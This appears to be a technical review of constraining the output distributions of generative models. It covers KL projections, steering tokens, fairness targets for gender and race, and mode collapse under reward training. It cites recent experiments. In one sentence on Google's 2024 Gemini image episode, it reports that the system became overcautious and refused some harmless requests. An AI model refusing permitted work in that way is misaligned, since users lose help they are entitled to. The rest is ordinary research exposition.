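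Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, used supervised training of this kind as a baseline. For each of 39 occupations, they generated a set of responses that matched the required proportions of, for example, men and women. This baseline was the second most accurate of the methods they compared, averaged over short-answer tasks on gender, race and sentiment. Their own method, which makes the model choose the attribute before it writes anything else, was the most accurate.

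One approach gives each attribute a steering token, such as one for "male" and one for "female", which the model produces immediately after the prompt. One part of the training objective is the KL divergence between the target proportions and the model's probabilities for these tokens. The other part trains the model to write text that agrees with the token, using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which raises the probability of examples marked desirable and lowers that of examples marked undesirable. To generate a response, the program draws a steering token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt and lets the model continue.

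The token turns a constraint on whole texts into a constraint on the probabilities at a single position, which the developer can read without drawing samples. When the attributes exclude one another, sampling from the I-projection also takes two steps, choosing an attribute and then writing as the base model would for that attribute. But the trained model won't automatically write that way, because its training texts determine how it writes after each token. The approach also becomes unwieldy when features overlap, since ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations.

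A model that draws tokens with the right probabilities can still miss the target if its text doesn't match the token. Suppose it draws the "female" and "male" tokens half the time each, but writes about a woman after 80% of the "female" tokens and 5% of the "male" ones, so that 42.5% of its texts are about women. A developer who measures these rates can have the model draw the "female" token 60% of the time to bring the share to one half. This works as long as the target lies between the two rates. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, short answers followed the tokens closely, but for the gender of characters in longer stories the method was no better than the alternatives.

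Errors generally rose the most when Jiang and colleagues removed the part of the objective that calibrates the token probabilities, but removing the other part also made the results worse. Their undesirable examples are a little puzzling because each pairs a token with text that matches it, so training never directly penalizes a mismatch. The link between token and text must come mostly from the desirable examples and from an initial phase of supervised training.

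### What a token-by-token model can represent

Better training can't close the whole gap if the tilt is too complicated for the network. To reproduce the tilt exactly, the network must in effect compute V(b), the average weight of all continuations, every time it writes a token. This is easy when a feature becomes clear early, as the subject's sex often does in a biography, but it can be very hard even when the feature itself is simple to compute.

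Khalifa and colleagues mention an extreme case that uses a hash function, which turns a text into a number that looks random and changes completely if one letter changes. Suppose the constraint allows only texts with an even hash, about half of all texts. The closest distribution that meets this constraint is only 0.69 nats from the base model, and anyone could sample from it by generating texts from the base model and discarding those with an odd hash, which takes two attempts on average. But a model that writes one token at a time would have to compute which last tokens give the whole text an even hash before choosing one. A network that can't compute the hash internally can't do this, however long it trains.

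Real constraints are rarely this awkward, but Khalifa and colleagues found signs of the same difficulty with the ordinary word "amazing". They generated a million texts with the smallest version of GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained the word. They then trained GPT-2 on all but 500 of these, which they held back to check for overfitting. When the model predicted the held-back texts best, only 56% of the texts it generated contained "amazing". Further training raised this share, but by then the model had begun to memorise its training texts.

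Every training text contained the word, so the result can't be due to training texts that missed the target. Khalifa and colleagues take the result as a hint that GPT-2 can't strictly satisfy some constraints without moving far from its original distribution. Another possible explanation is that about 4,100 training texts are too few, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Their main method also fell short when every text had to have some property. Across 17 such experiments, the average share of texts with the required property was still rising after 30,000 training steps but had not reached 100%.

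### Correcting the samples afterwards

A developer can make up for imperfect training by rejecting some of the model's outputs. If 40% of a trained model's biographies are about women and the target is 50%, the developer can keep all of those and two thirds of the others. This takes 1.25 attempts on average for each biography kept, compared with 6.76 to reach the same target with the base model. If 56% of a model's texts contain a required word, discarding the rest takes 1.8 attempts per text kept, compared with 217 for the base model in the "amazing" experiment.

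This corrects the share but not any changes that training made within each group. To recover the I-projection exactly, the program has to accept each text x with probability proportional to P(x)/π(x), which requires an upper limit on this ratio over all possible texts. Nobody can check such a limit for a large network, and a single text that training made far too unlikely can make the required limit enormous.

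Markov chain Monte Carlo methods do not need an upper limit on the ratio P(x)/π(x). They propose a new text, compare its ratio with that of the current text, and move to the new text with a probability that depends on the comparison. In the long run, the texts follow the I-projection. Khalifa and colleagues suggest using such a method to close the gap that training leaves, but warn that it can be extremely slow and that it is hard to tell when it has run long enough.

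Rejecting samples from the base model becomes impractical when there are many independent constraints. In the simulation by Smith and colleagues, raising a coordinate from 50% to 80% multiplies the number of attempts by 1.6, so ten constraints take about 110 attempts per sample and 30 take about 1.3 million. For diffusion models, recent work has made it efficient to sample from tilts whose exponent is linear in the output, and *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) shows that this is enough to handle a broad class of convex rewards that depend on only a few dimensions. Yes-or-no features, such as whether a picture shows a woman, generally aren't convex, so this result doesn't cover the proportions in most of the examples here.

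## Fairness as target proportions

The main experiments with distributional constraints on language models have set targets for gender, and the starting models' outputs are usually far from any target a developer would choose. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model (1,000 from DeepSeek), requesting each one separately so that a model couldn't balance one profile against another. In the median occupation, the most common gender accounted for 100% of profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% from GPT-4 and 89% from Gemini.

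The models sometimes reverse the real gender majority instead of exaggerating it. This happened in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and in 20 of those most of the profiles were of women. About 23% of US chefs are women, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini did the same for software developers, making 85% of them women, compared with 20% in the workforce.

Race was skewed too. Averaged over models and occupations, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points below the official labour statistics and the share of Black workers 9 points below, while the shares of Hispanic and Asian workers were 17 and 12 points above. Gemini's profiles were about as racially varied as the workforce, with an average entropy of 1.26 bits compared with 1.32, so a floor on diversity would have detected little of this skew. But they included a far smaller share of White workers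 than the workforce, and 99.9% of the housekeepers were Hispanic.

Ordinary training already shifts these shares, even without a stated target. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) show this in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* using OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The fine-tuning data don't explain the shift, because they contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and their mentions of these occupations were mostly male.

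### Three experiments

Khalifa and colleagues ran the earliest of the three experiments in 2020 with the smallest GPT-2, which they had trained on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Women were the subjects of only 7.4% of the biographies the model wrote, compared with 18.6% of those on English Wikipedia in a 2015 count that Khalifa and colleagues cite. Training toward a target of 50% raised the model's share to 36.7%, closing about two thirds of the gap.

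In four further runs, they also required every biography to be about one type of profession, which a word list detected.

| Profession required in every biography | Its share before | Its share after | Women after (target 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.7% |
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business and politics | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

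Science started as the rarest profession and ended furthest from both targets. The last column counts women among all biographies, including the quarter that weren't about scientists, so the share of women among the scientists could be anything from 4.7%, if all the other biographies were about women, to 38.6%, if none were. The two constraints together imply that half of the scientists are women only if the model meets the science constraint exactly.

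Another run had targets for four professions and none for women. Art rose from 10.9% to 31.6% and science from 1.5% to 20.1%, each against a target of 40%. Sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9% against a target of 10%, and business stayed near its target of 10%.

Smith and colleagues used a much larger model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, and asked it for short children's stories about a character with a named profession. Only 18% of the stories about lawyers had a female lawyer, although 41% of US lawyers were women in 2024. Asking in the prompt for male and female characters with equal probability reduced the imbalance but left much of it. Smith and colleagues then trained the model with one constraint for each of eight professions. Each story scored 1 for a female character, −1 for a male one and 0 if the gender was unclear, and the average score for each profession had to be 0.

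Smith and colleagues' relax loss, which penalises the squared violation, left less than a third as much imbalance as the method of Khalifa and colleagues, but it also moved the model further from the base. Some of that extra distance is unavoidable, because a model has to move further to get closer to parity. Going from 18% women to 50% takes at least 0.26 nats. Their reward loss, which turns the constraints into an ordinary reward, did slightly better than Khalifa and colleagues' method at the same distance. Even the model that moved furthest had a symmetrised KL divergence from the base model below 1.7 nats, or less than 0.01 nats per token, and Smith and colleagues saw no loss of quality in sample stories.

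They also tested six professions left out of training. Four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced. The objective covers only the professions used in training, so its effect on others depends on how the network generalises.

Jiang and colleagues trained four models with between one and eight billion parameters and asked them directly for the gender of a worker in a given occupation. They measured the absolute difference between the share of each answer and its target, averaged over occupations. One set of targets came from official statistics, and the other was 50% for every occupation. The table shows their reported errors for gender, averaged over the four models and over separate lists of British and American occupations.

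| Method | Error, real-world shares | Error, even shares |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Supervised training on data with the target shares | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Steering tokens | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Since Jiang and colleagues took only 100 answers per occupation, even a model with a true share of 50% would have an average measured error of about 0.04. When the target was equal shares, plain supervised training therefore came close to the best measurable result, and did as well as their method with steering tokens. It did worse when the targets were real-world shares. Women are 21% of American software developers, but the share of "female" answers for this occupation fell from 8% to 2% after training.

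Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. On even targets, all four models had an error of 0.50, which means that every answer for a given occupation had the same gender. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to DPO pushing a model toward a single best answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because half of the preferred answers were male and half were female. Evenly split preferences imply equal rewards, so the optimum is the reference model DPO starts from, whatever its gender shares. But DPO greatly magnifies any imbalance. If 60% of the pairs favour one gender, the implied difference in reward is log 1.5, and with β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds of that gender rise by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. Small accidental imbalances during training may therefore have been enough to make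 all the answers for an occupation the same gender.

Stories were much harder. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a day in the life of a worker, with an even gender split as the target, every method had an error of at least 0.25, barely better than no training. Smith and colleagues had more success with stories, perhaps because their training repeatedly measures the model's own stories and corrects the remaining imbalance. Supervised training only fits the model to a balanced dataset, without measuring what the model produces.

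### Where the shares are counted

A model that always writes about women for half of the prompts and always about men for the other half meets a pooled constraint of 50% women. Van der Linden and colleagues found something close to this in their audit. Women were slightly overrepresented on average across occupations, but most occupations had nearly all women or nearly all men, so checking only the overall share would have missed most of the problem.

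Training with a pooled constraint doesn't remove such a pattern and can make parts of it worse. Suppose half of the requests are for stories about a secretary and half for stories about a carpenter, and the base model makes 90% of the secretaries and 2% of the carpenters women. The overall share is 46%. A pooled constraint has a single multiplier, so the model that meets it while staying closest to the base model multiplies the odds of a woman by the same factor for every prompt. Reaching 50% overall requires a factor of 7/3. This raises the share of women from 2% to 4.5% among the carpenters, but also from 90% to 95.5% among the secretaries.

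This change requires an average divergence of only 0.016 nats per story. Making half of the secretaries and half of the carpenters women requires 0.89 nats, so minimising the divergence will never produce parity within each occupation unless the developer specifies it. The pooled share of women also depends on what users request. If three quarters of requests were about carpenters, the same trained model would write about women only 27% of the time.

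The training stages that Gadhia and colleagues studied acted much like a single multiplier. Female characters became more common overall, but the occupational stereotypes remained. Across all stages, compared with the odds for an artist, the odds of a female character were about eight times as high for a secretary and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter.

Per-prompt constraints avoid this, but the developer has to decide what counts as the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues worded their question in 100 ways for each occupation and measured the share over all 100 answers, so a model could in principle score perfectly by always answering "male" to half the wordings and "female" to the rest. A list of prompts also can't cover every request users will make. When Jiang and colleagues trained models on the British occupations and tested them on the American ones, the error of supervised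 training on even targets rose to between 0.085 and 0.189, depending on the model.

### Groups within groups

The outputs for every prompt can match the target share for each attribute and still be skewed in how the attributes combine. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a program that accepts only black men and white women. If sex and race are independent and evenly split, the program accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but it rejects every black woman and every white man.

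The I-projection is prone to a milder form of this because it preserves associations from the base model. Suppose 9% of the characters in a model's stories are Black men, 1% are Black women, 60% are other men and 30% are other women. A developer requires half of the characters to be women and half to be Black. The tilt has one factor for women and one for Black characters, and these cancel out of the odds ratio between sex and race, which stays at 2/9. The new model meets both constraints exactly, but women make up only 32% of its Black characters, compared with 68% of the others.

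To remove the gap, the developer can require half of the Black characters to be women. With B for Black characters and F for women, the constraint is E[1_B(1_F − 0.5)] = 0. Covering every such group is difficult because there are so many. Ten yes-or-no attributes, each of which a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore, give 3^10 = 59,049 overlapping groups. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated group in a rich collection is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary machine learning can often find one in practice.

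Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar requirement for predictions in *Multicalibration*. A program's predicted probabilities have to match the actual frequencies within every group in a large collection of overlapping groups. Their algorithm looks for a group in which the predictions are off, corrects them there, and repeats until it finds no such group.

The same loop works for a generative model, and the Pythagorean identity limits how long it can take. Let p* be the closest distribution to the base model that meets all the constraints, and let p_t be the distribution after t corrections. If some group still violates its constraint by more than ε, replace p_t with its I-projection onto that one constraint, p_{t+1}. Since p* meets this constraint too,

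KL(p*‖p_t) = KL(p*‖p_{t+1}) + KL(p_{t+1}‖p_t).

The last term is at least 2ε² by Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far an average can move for a given divergence. Each correction therefore brings the model at least 2ε² closer to p*, so there can be at most KL(p*‖a)/(2ε²) corrections. If p* is 1 nat from the base model and ε is 0.05, the limit is 200 corrections, whether the collection has a hundred groups or 59,049.

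The bound assumes that the constraints are compatible and that each projection is exact, but training a network only approximates the projections. The bound also gives little protection to small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the outputs, the average of its feature can be at most 0.005 from zero, even if everyone in the group has the same sex. With ε at 0.05, any group below 10% of the outputs passes automatically. Kearns and colleagues also let the permitted gap grow as a group gets smaller, because nobody can estimate a share reliably from a few cases. So people with a rare combination of attributes are the most likely to be overlooked.

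### How a constraint on doctors makes doctors rarer

When a model chooses its own subjects, requiring half of its doctors to be women also makes doctors rarer. Suppose 20% of the model's free-form stories feature a doctor, and 10% of those doctors are women. As in an earlier example, the tilt multiplies the weight of each story about a woman doctor by 3 and that of each story about another doctor by 1/3, which cuts the total weight of the doctor stories from 0.2 to 0.12. The other stories keep their weight of 0.8, so after normalisation doctors appear in 0.12/0.92, or 13.0%, of all stories.

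More generally, if A is the share of women within a profession, requiring parity multiplies the total weight of its stories by 2√(A(1 − A)) before normalisation. This factor is 1 when A is one half and less than 1 otherwise. The table shows the effect on a profession that starts in 20% of stories.

| Women in the profession before | Factor on the profession's weight | Share of stories afterwards |
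|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 30% | 0.92 | 18.6% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 16.7% |
| 10% | 0.60 | 13.0% |
| 5% | 0.44 | 9.8% |
| 1% | 0.20 | 4.7% |

The factor is the same for a profession with 10% men as for one with 10% women. Requiring parity in every profession would therefore reduce how often the most stereotyped professions appear by the largest factor, whether they skew male or female. A rule meant to change the gender balance among nurses and engineers could cause a model to generate fewer stories about both.

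Philosophers know this effect from a puzzle that Bas van Fraassen published in 1981. A soldier named Judy Benjamin is lost. She thinks she is equally likely to be in friendly or enemy territory and, if she is in enemy territory, equally likely to be in either of its two parts. Headquarters then radios that if she is in enemy territory, the probability that she is in the first part is 3/4. If she adopts the closest distribution in KL divergence that fits the message, her probability of being in friendly territory rises from 50% to 53.3%, even though the message seems to give her no information about whether she is in enemy territory.

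This is a strong objection to the rule as a way of forming beliefs, but for a generative model the result at least has an understandable cause. Suppose the base model writes many batches of stories, and the developer keeps only those in which half of the doctors happen to be women. A batch with few doctors is more likely to pass by luck, so doctors are rarer in the batches that remain. The I-projection describes those batches correctly, but they aren't what the developer wanted.

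A second constraint again fixes the problem, this time by keeping doctors in 20% of the stories. Each story about a woman doctor then becomes 5 times as likely, each story about any other doctor becomes 0.56 times as likely, and the probabilities of all other stories stay the same. The divergence rises only slightly, from 0.083 to 0.102 nats. But the developer has to anticipate the problem, and if there are many professions, each one needs its own extra constraint.

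Prompts that name the profession avoid the effect. Users decide how often they ask for stories about doctors, and every story that follows such a prompt is about a doctor, so the model can't move probability to stories without one. This is a good reason to set constraints for each profession prompt separately, as Smith and colleagues did. Their scoring still allows a small version of the effect, because a story with an unclear gender scores 0 and so moves the average closer to zero. If 18% of the stories about lawyers had a woman, 77% a man and 5% an unclear gender, the closest balanced model would raise the unclear share to 6.3%.

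### Which shares to aim for

The mathematics works for any attainable target and does not determine which one to choose. In a study of image searches for occupations, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) distinguished results that match each group's real-world share, results that exaggerate the differences between those shares, and results that show each group equally. Hardly anyone defends exaggeration, so the dispute is mostly between real-world shares and equal ones.

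The case for matching real shares is that people learn from what they see. Kay and colleagues found that changing the mix of men and women in search results shifted people's estimates of the real proportions. Jiang and colleagues add that some uses, such as medical diagnosis, depend on accurate statistics, but warn that copying real shares can also reinforce existing inequalities. Both recent audits compare their models with US labour statistics without treating those figures as the goal. Van der Linden and colleagues call them a descriptive baseline, and Gadhia and colleagues say explicitly that models need not match them.

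Real shares also depend on which population is counted. A developer who wants realistic biographies could use the 18.6% of Wikipedia biographies that are about women, or the roughly equal numbers of women and men who have lived. For occupations, the share varies by country and year. US figures for 2024 may not apply to a children's story about a lawyer, because the story may be set in another country or year, or in no real place.

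Defenders of equal shares regard an invented character as a choice rather than a report of reality. Jiang and colleagues use even targets because they think a language model should not favour either gender in such cases, for example in educational texts. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which people found it easier to imagine themselves in a career when they saw people like themselves in it. They also note that balanced pictures can hide inequalities that still exist.

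For race, equal shares depend on how the groups are defined. Jiang and colleagues used five categories from US statistics, so the even target gives 20% each to White workers and to Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, who are well under 1% of the US population. Merging two categories would change every target from 20% to 25%. The problem is milder for gender, because experiments and labour statistics usually allow only two values.

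For some occupations, the choice between parity and the real-world share matters less because both targets require a change in the same direction. In Gemma's outputs, 18% of lawyers are women, which is too low by either standard. Raising this to the real share of 41% takes 0.14 nats, more than half of the 0.26 needed for parity. In Gemini's outputs, 85% of software developers are women, and both targets require a lower share.

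A third position leaves the choice to the user. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system for image generators in which users can ask for equal shares, shares based on statistics or shares they choose themselves. A language model looks up figures, with sources and a confidence rating, and writes a separate prompt for each group. For 60 pictures of doctors with three skin tones in equal numbers, the system requests 20 of each. It divides the set by count instead of making independent random draws, so the requests match the target exactly, apart from rounding.

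The pictures don't always match the requests, so Nizam and Davis measure skin tone afterwards. In their main test model's images of high-status occupations such as doctor, the share of the darkest two of six skin types rose from less than 2% to 30% after they asked for equal shares. Across four image models, the squared deviation from equal shares fell by 69% to 91% on average. Of three earlier methods they ran for comparison, Fair Diffusion improved the balance on average, but EntiGen and ITI-GEN overshot so far that their images were less balanced than with no intervention. With EntiGen, 93% of the images for low-status occupations showed dark skin, against a target of a third. Nizam and Davis suggest that words for dark skin affect image models strongly and words for light skin hardly at all, because captions in the training data rarely mention light skin. Without a stated target, it would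 be hard to tell that EntiGen and ITI-GEN had overshot.

Declaring a target lets people criticise it, but the target can still be wrong. Nizam and Davis point out that someone could use the same system to exclude a group entirely. Most people who want a picture of a doctor will never state a target, so the system still needs a default. Nizam and Davis's system defaults to equal shares when no reliable statistics are available.

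### When the context fixes the answer

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of people of colour as German soldiers in the Second World War, and similarly implausible pictures of popes and American founding fathers. Within weeks of launching the system, Google stopped it from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned it to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

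The episode is better evidence against applying one diversity target to every prompt than against diversity targets in general, though it is often taken as the latter. A request for "a doctor" leaves the doctor's appearance open, whereas a request for a German soldier in 1943 largely determines what the soldier should look like. A developer could exempt prompts about particular people, places and periods, but would need a rule or classifier to recognise them, and it will sometimes be wrong.

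A pooled constraint is safer here than a per-prompt one. Suppose the base model shows a person of colour in 0.1% of its pictures of such soldiers. If a pooled constraint multiplies the odds by five for all prompts, the share rises only to 0.5%. A constraint of 50% on this prompt alone would multiply the odds by 999. The pooled constraint leaves the model's confident answers mostly intact, which protects its historical knowledge but also its stereotypes about carpenters. The divergence doesn't distinguish knowledge from stereotypes, because it measures only how sure the base model was. Reaching parity takes 2.8 nats for the soldiers and 1.3 nats for carpenters, if 2% of the carpenters are women at the start. A person has to judge from facts about the world whether the model had good grounds to be sure, and has to do so separately for different kinds of prompt.

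### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two results show that reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) required a score to mean the same thing in both groups, so that if 30% of the people with a given score in one group default on a loan, 30% of those with that score in the other group do too. They also required people who default to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who repay. They proved that a score can meet all three requirements only if the groups have equal default rates or the score predicts perfectly. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, Chouldechova (2017) derived a similar conflict for yes-or-no predictions.

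Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group default and 20 of 100 in another. A program identifies 80% of the defaulters in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do default. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. This means it flags 20% of the people who repay in the first group but only 5% in the second. No adjustment can remove this difference while the other two rates stay equal between the groups.

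A developer can still make half of the doctors in invented stories women. An invented doctor has no true gender that the model could get wrong, so there are no error rates to equalise. If a model writes stories about borrowers, the developer can also choose how often the characters in each group default, and can make those rates equal, which is one of the cases where the theorems do not apply.

The theorems do apply when the same model assesses real loan applicants or summarises their files for whoever decides. Default rates are then facts about the applicants, and setting a target share for the model's decisions affects its errors. If the program flagged 35 people in each group of the example, at least 15 of those flagged in the second group would have repaid, and at least 15 defaulters in the first group would go unflagged.

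## Diversity and the collapse of reward-trained models

Many tasks have more than one right answer. A theorem may have several proofs, and a programming exercise usually has many working solutions. If each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong answer gets 0, a model that always gives the same correct answer gets the same reward as one that gives all of them in turn. Training with such a reward often leads to mode collapse, in which the model concentrates on a few of the outputs it could acceptably give.

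### One try and many tries

Researchers usually detect collapse by giving a model several tries at each problem and measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one try, while a trained model always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one try per problem (pass@1), the base model solves about five and the trained model solves 60. After 18 tries per problem, the base model has also solved about 60, and after 100 it has solved about 99, while the trained model has still solved only 60.

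Real results can look much like this. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and tested it on 200 problems. One of their algorithms was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The GRPO model did much better than the base model on a single try, but with 16 tries the base model overtook it. Training had made many problems easy, but the GRPO model could not solve some others in 256 tries, even though the base model solved them now and then. For one problem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical. According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), this kind of training often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k.

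The GRPO model that fell behind was trained without a KL penalty, as in some recent recipes. When Kruszewski and colleagues added one with β = 0.1, training still improved pass@1 and hardly changed pass@256. So the first result is stronger evidence against training on correctness alone than against KL-regularised training.

Pass@k is also only an indirect measure of variety. A model that knew one proof of every theorem and always gave it would have a perfect pass@k for every k. Coverage probably falls because the model favours approaches that work on most problems and stops trying the unusual ones that a few problems need. Consistent with this, Kruszewski and colleagues found that models whose proofs drew on a wider range of lemmas generally had a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1. The filtered model would score perfectly on both measures for every problem the base model can solve at all,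 so a fall in coverage shows that training has not produced the filtered model.

### When a small penalty favours a few outputs

In theory, KL-regularised training approaches the filtered model as β goes to zero. Dymetman, who also worked on the Lean experiments, explains why training can end up somewhere else. If s and s′ are the shares of valid outputs from two models π and π′, their objectives differ by

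J(π′) − J(π) = (s′ − s) − β[KL(π′‖a) − KL(π‖a)].

When β is small, the more valid of two models scores higher, however much variety it has lost. The filtered model still scores highest of all, since it is the fully valid distribution closest to the base model. But if the network can't represent the filtered model, training selects from imperfect models instead.

Dymetman compares two such candidates in an example with five outputs, three of them valid. The first is almost a copy of the filtered model but puts 7% of its probability on invalid outputs. The second puts 2% on invalid outputs but 88% on a single valid output. Their total variation distances from the filtered model are 0.07 and 0.54. The second candidate puts 0.05 more probability on valid outputs and diverges from the base model by 0.78 nats more, so it scores higher on the objective once β falls below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064.

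Concentrated models are also easy for a network to represent. A network can produce one valid text every time by learning only which token comes next at each position, but to match the filtered model it has to coordinate its choices across all valid texts. The word "amazing" seemed to cause this difficulty for GPT-2.

A second example is small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are the 27 sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens are equal. Nine sequences are valid, and the base model produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. The trained model has to be a bigram model, which chooses the third token based only on the second. Dymetman started from the base model and maximised the KL-regularised objective by gradient ascent for several values of β. The table shows the results, with λ = 1/β.

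| λ | Entropy in nats | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over many others |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |

At λ = 5, three sequences have 97% of the probability, and at λ = 10 one sequence does. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and assigns 49% of its probability to the six valid sequences that have almost none at λ = 5.

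A bigram model picks each token based only on the one before it, so the third token is guaranteed to match the first only if each possible second token follows a single first token. With three possible second tokens, a bigram model that is always valid can therefore produce at most three of the nine valid sequences.

Better approximations to the filtered model exist within the same class. Dymetman found one with a total variation distance of about 0.37 from the filtered model, compared with 0.67 for the collapsed model. The bigram model closest to the filtered model in forward KL divergence is 1.0 nats away, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed model. But its outputs are valid only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model's. It preserves variety better, but would be of little use to a developer who wanted correct answers.

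The last step, from three sequences to one, has a different cause. Gradient ascent must have missed a better solution, because a bigram model can produce 000, 111 and 222 in the proportions of the base model. This model is just as valid as one that produces only 000, and it is closer to the base model, so it has a higher objective at every β. Dymetman reports the same problem with an unrestricted model that can represent the filtered model exactly: training at a large λ still collapsed, because the steep early gain in validity pushed the model toward a single output. Starting from a solution for a moderate λ greatly reduced the collapse.

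### Is the target itself too narrow?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective would often produce narrow models even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. Their argument starts from the ratio of two outputs' probabilities at the optimum:

p_β(x)/p_β(y) = (a(x)/a(y)) · exp((r(x) − r(y))/β).

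Small differences in reward therefore become very large differences in probability. With β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, an output with a reward 0.1 higher than another's becomes about 10^43 times as likely, if the base model assigns both the same probability. This matters for graded rewards, such as scores from a model of human preferences, because two equally good answers rarely get exactly the same score.

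With a reward of 1 or 0, no choice of β changes the relative probabilities of the correct answers, however uneven they are in the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse, because they call a solution diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability. Reversing the penalty to KL(a‖π) changes the optimum to βa(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1, but equally rewarded answers still keep their ratios from the base model.

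The two papers give the same optimum for a correct-or-incorrect reward. Dymetman considers it the right target and thinks the problem is that training fails to reach it. GX-Chen and colleagues think the target itself is often wrong, because it preserves any imbalance in the base model. A more flexible network and a better optimiser would solve the problem Dymetman describes, but not the one GX-Chen and colleagues describe.

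Which complaint is justified depends on why the base model gives some correct answers more often than others. The filtered model should keep a preference for short, clear proofs over rambling ones. But if the base model nearly always answers heads when asked to flip a coin, keeping that preference is the same mistake as keeping the base model's share of actresses.

### Collapse on the way to the target

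Neither account of the target explains why a model would stop giving an answer that the target keeps. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path that training takes. Under exact gradient ascent on the average reward, with one adjustable number for each output, the logarithm of the ratio p_i/p_j changes at the rate

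p_i(r_i − r̄) − p_j(r_j − r̄),

where r̄ is the current average reward. Each output's push is multiplied by its own probability, so of two equally good answers, the more common one gains faster.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The filtered model would give the first answer 60% of the time. If exact gradient ascent runs until 99% of the answers are correct, the first answer makes up 83% of the correct ones, rising to 93% when 99.9% are correct. This happens even without sampling noise or limits on what the model can represent.

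A KL penalty can prevent collapse, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable whatever regularisation a developer uses. With the penalty, the objective is no longer just the average reward, and in this example its only optimum has the two correct answers in the ratio 60 to 40. The penalty has to be strong enough, and training long enough, to undo the early imbalance.

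An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues also suggests that the path training takes matters. They trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Across a range of β values and several random seeds, all but one run with the ordinary objective ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. But the optimum keeps the base model's ratio, so it can't explain such a complete collapse unless the base model almost never produced 2. Nor can it explain any run that settled on 2. DPO's collapse on evenly split genders likewise went further than its objective required.

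### Variety along named features

Moment constraints address this by specifying what share of outputs should have each property. Smith and colleagues tried this on two protein-design models, Genie2 and ESM3-open. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and parts of the chain fold into helices or flat strands. Both models produced few proteins with many strands. One reason is that developers reduce the randomness of such models to avoid implausible structures, which also reduces variety.

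The constraints used pairs of thresholds to describe the joint distribution of helices and strands. One constraint might require that designs with at most 40% of the chain in helices and at most 20% in strands be as common as they are among natural proteins. Smith and colleagues used up to 99 such pairs and took the targets from CATH, a database of natural protein structures. Training with the relax loss reduced the symmetrised KL divergence between the model's mix of structures and the natural one by a factor of more than four for Genie2 and about two for ESM3-open.

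Training on the constraints raised the share of failed designs, but much less than making the models more random did. For Genie2, 14% of designs failed after this training, compared with 74% at full sampling noise. Raising ESM3-open's temperature to 1 made 97% of its designs fail. Extra randomness makes rare structures more common whether they are useful or broken, which is a practical reason not to increase variety in general when only one kind is missing.

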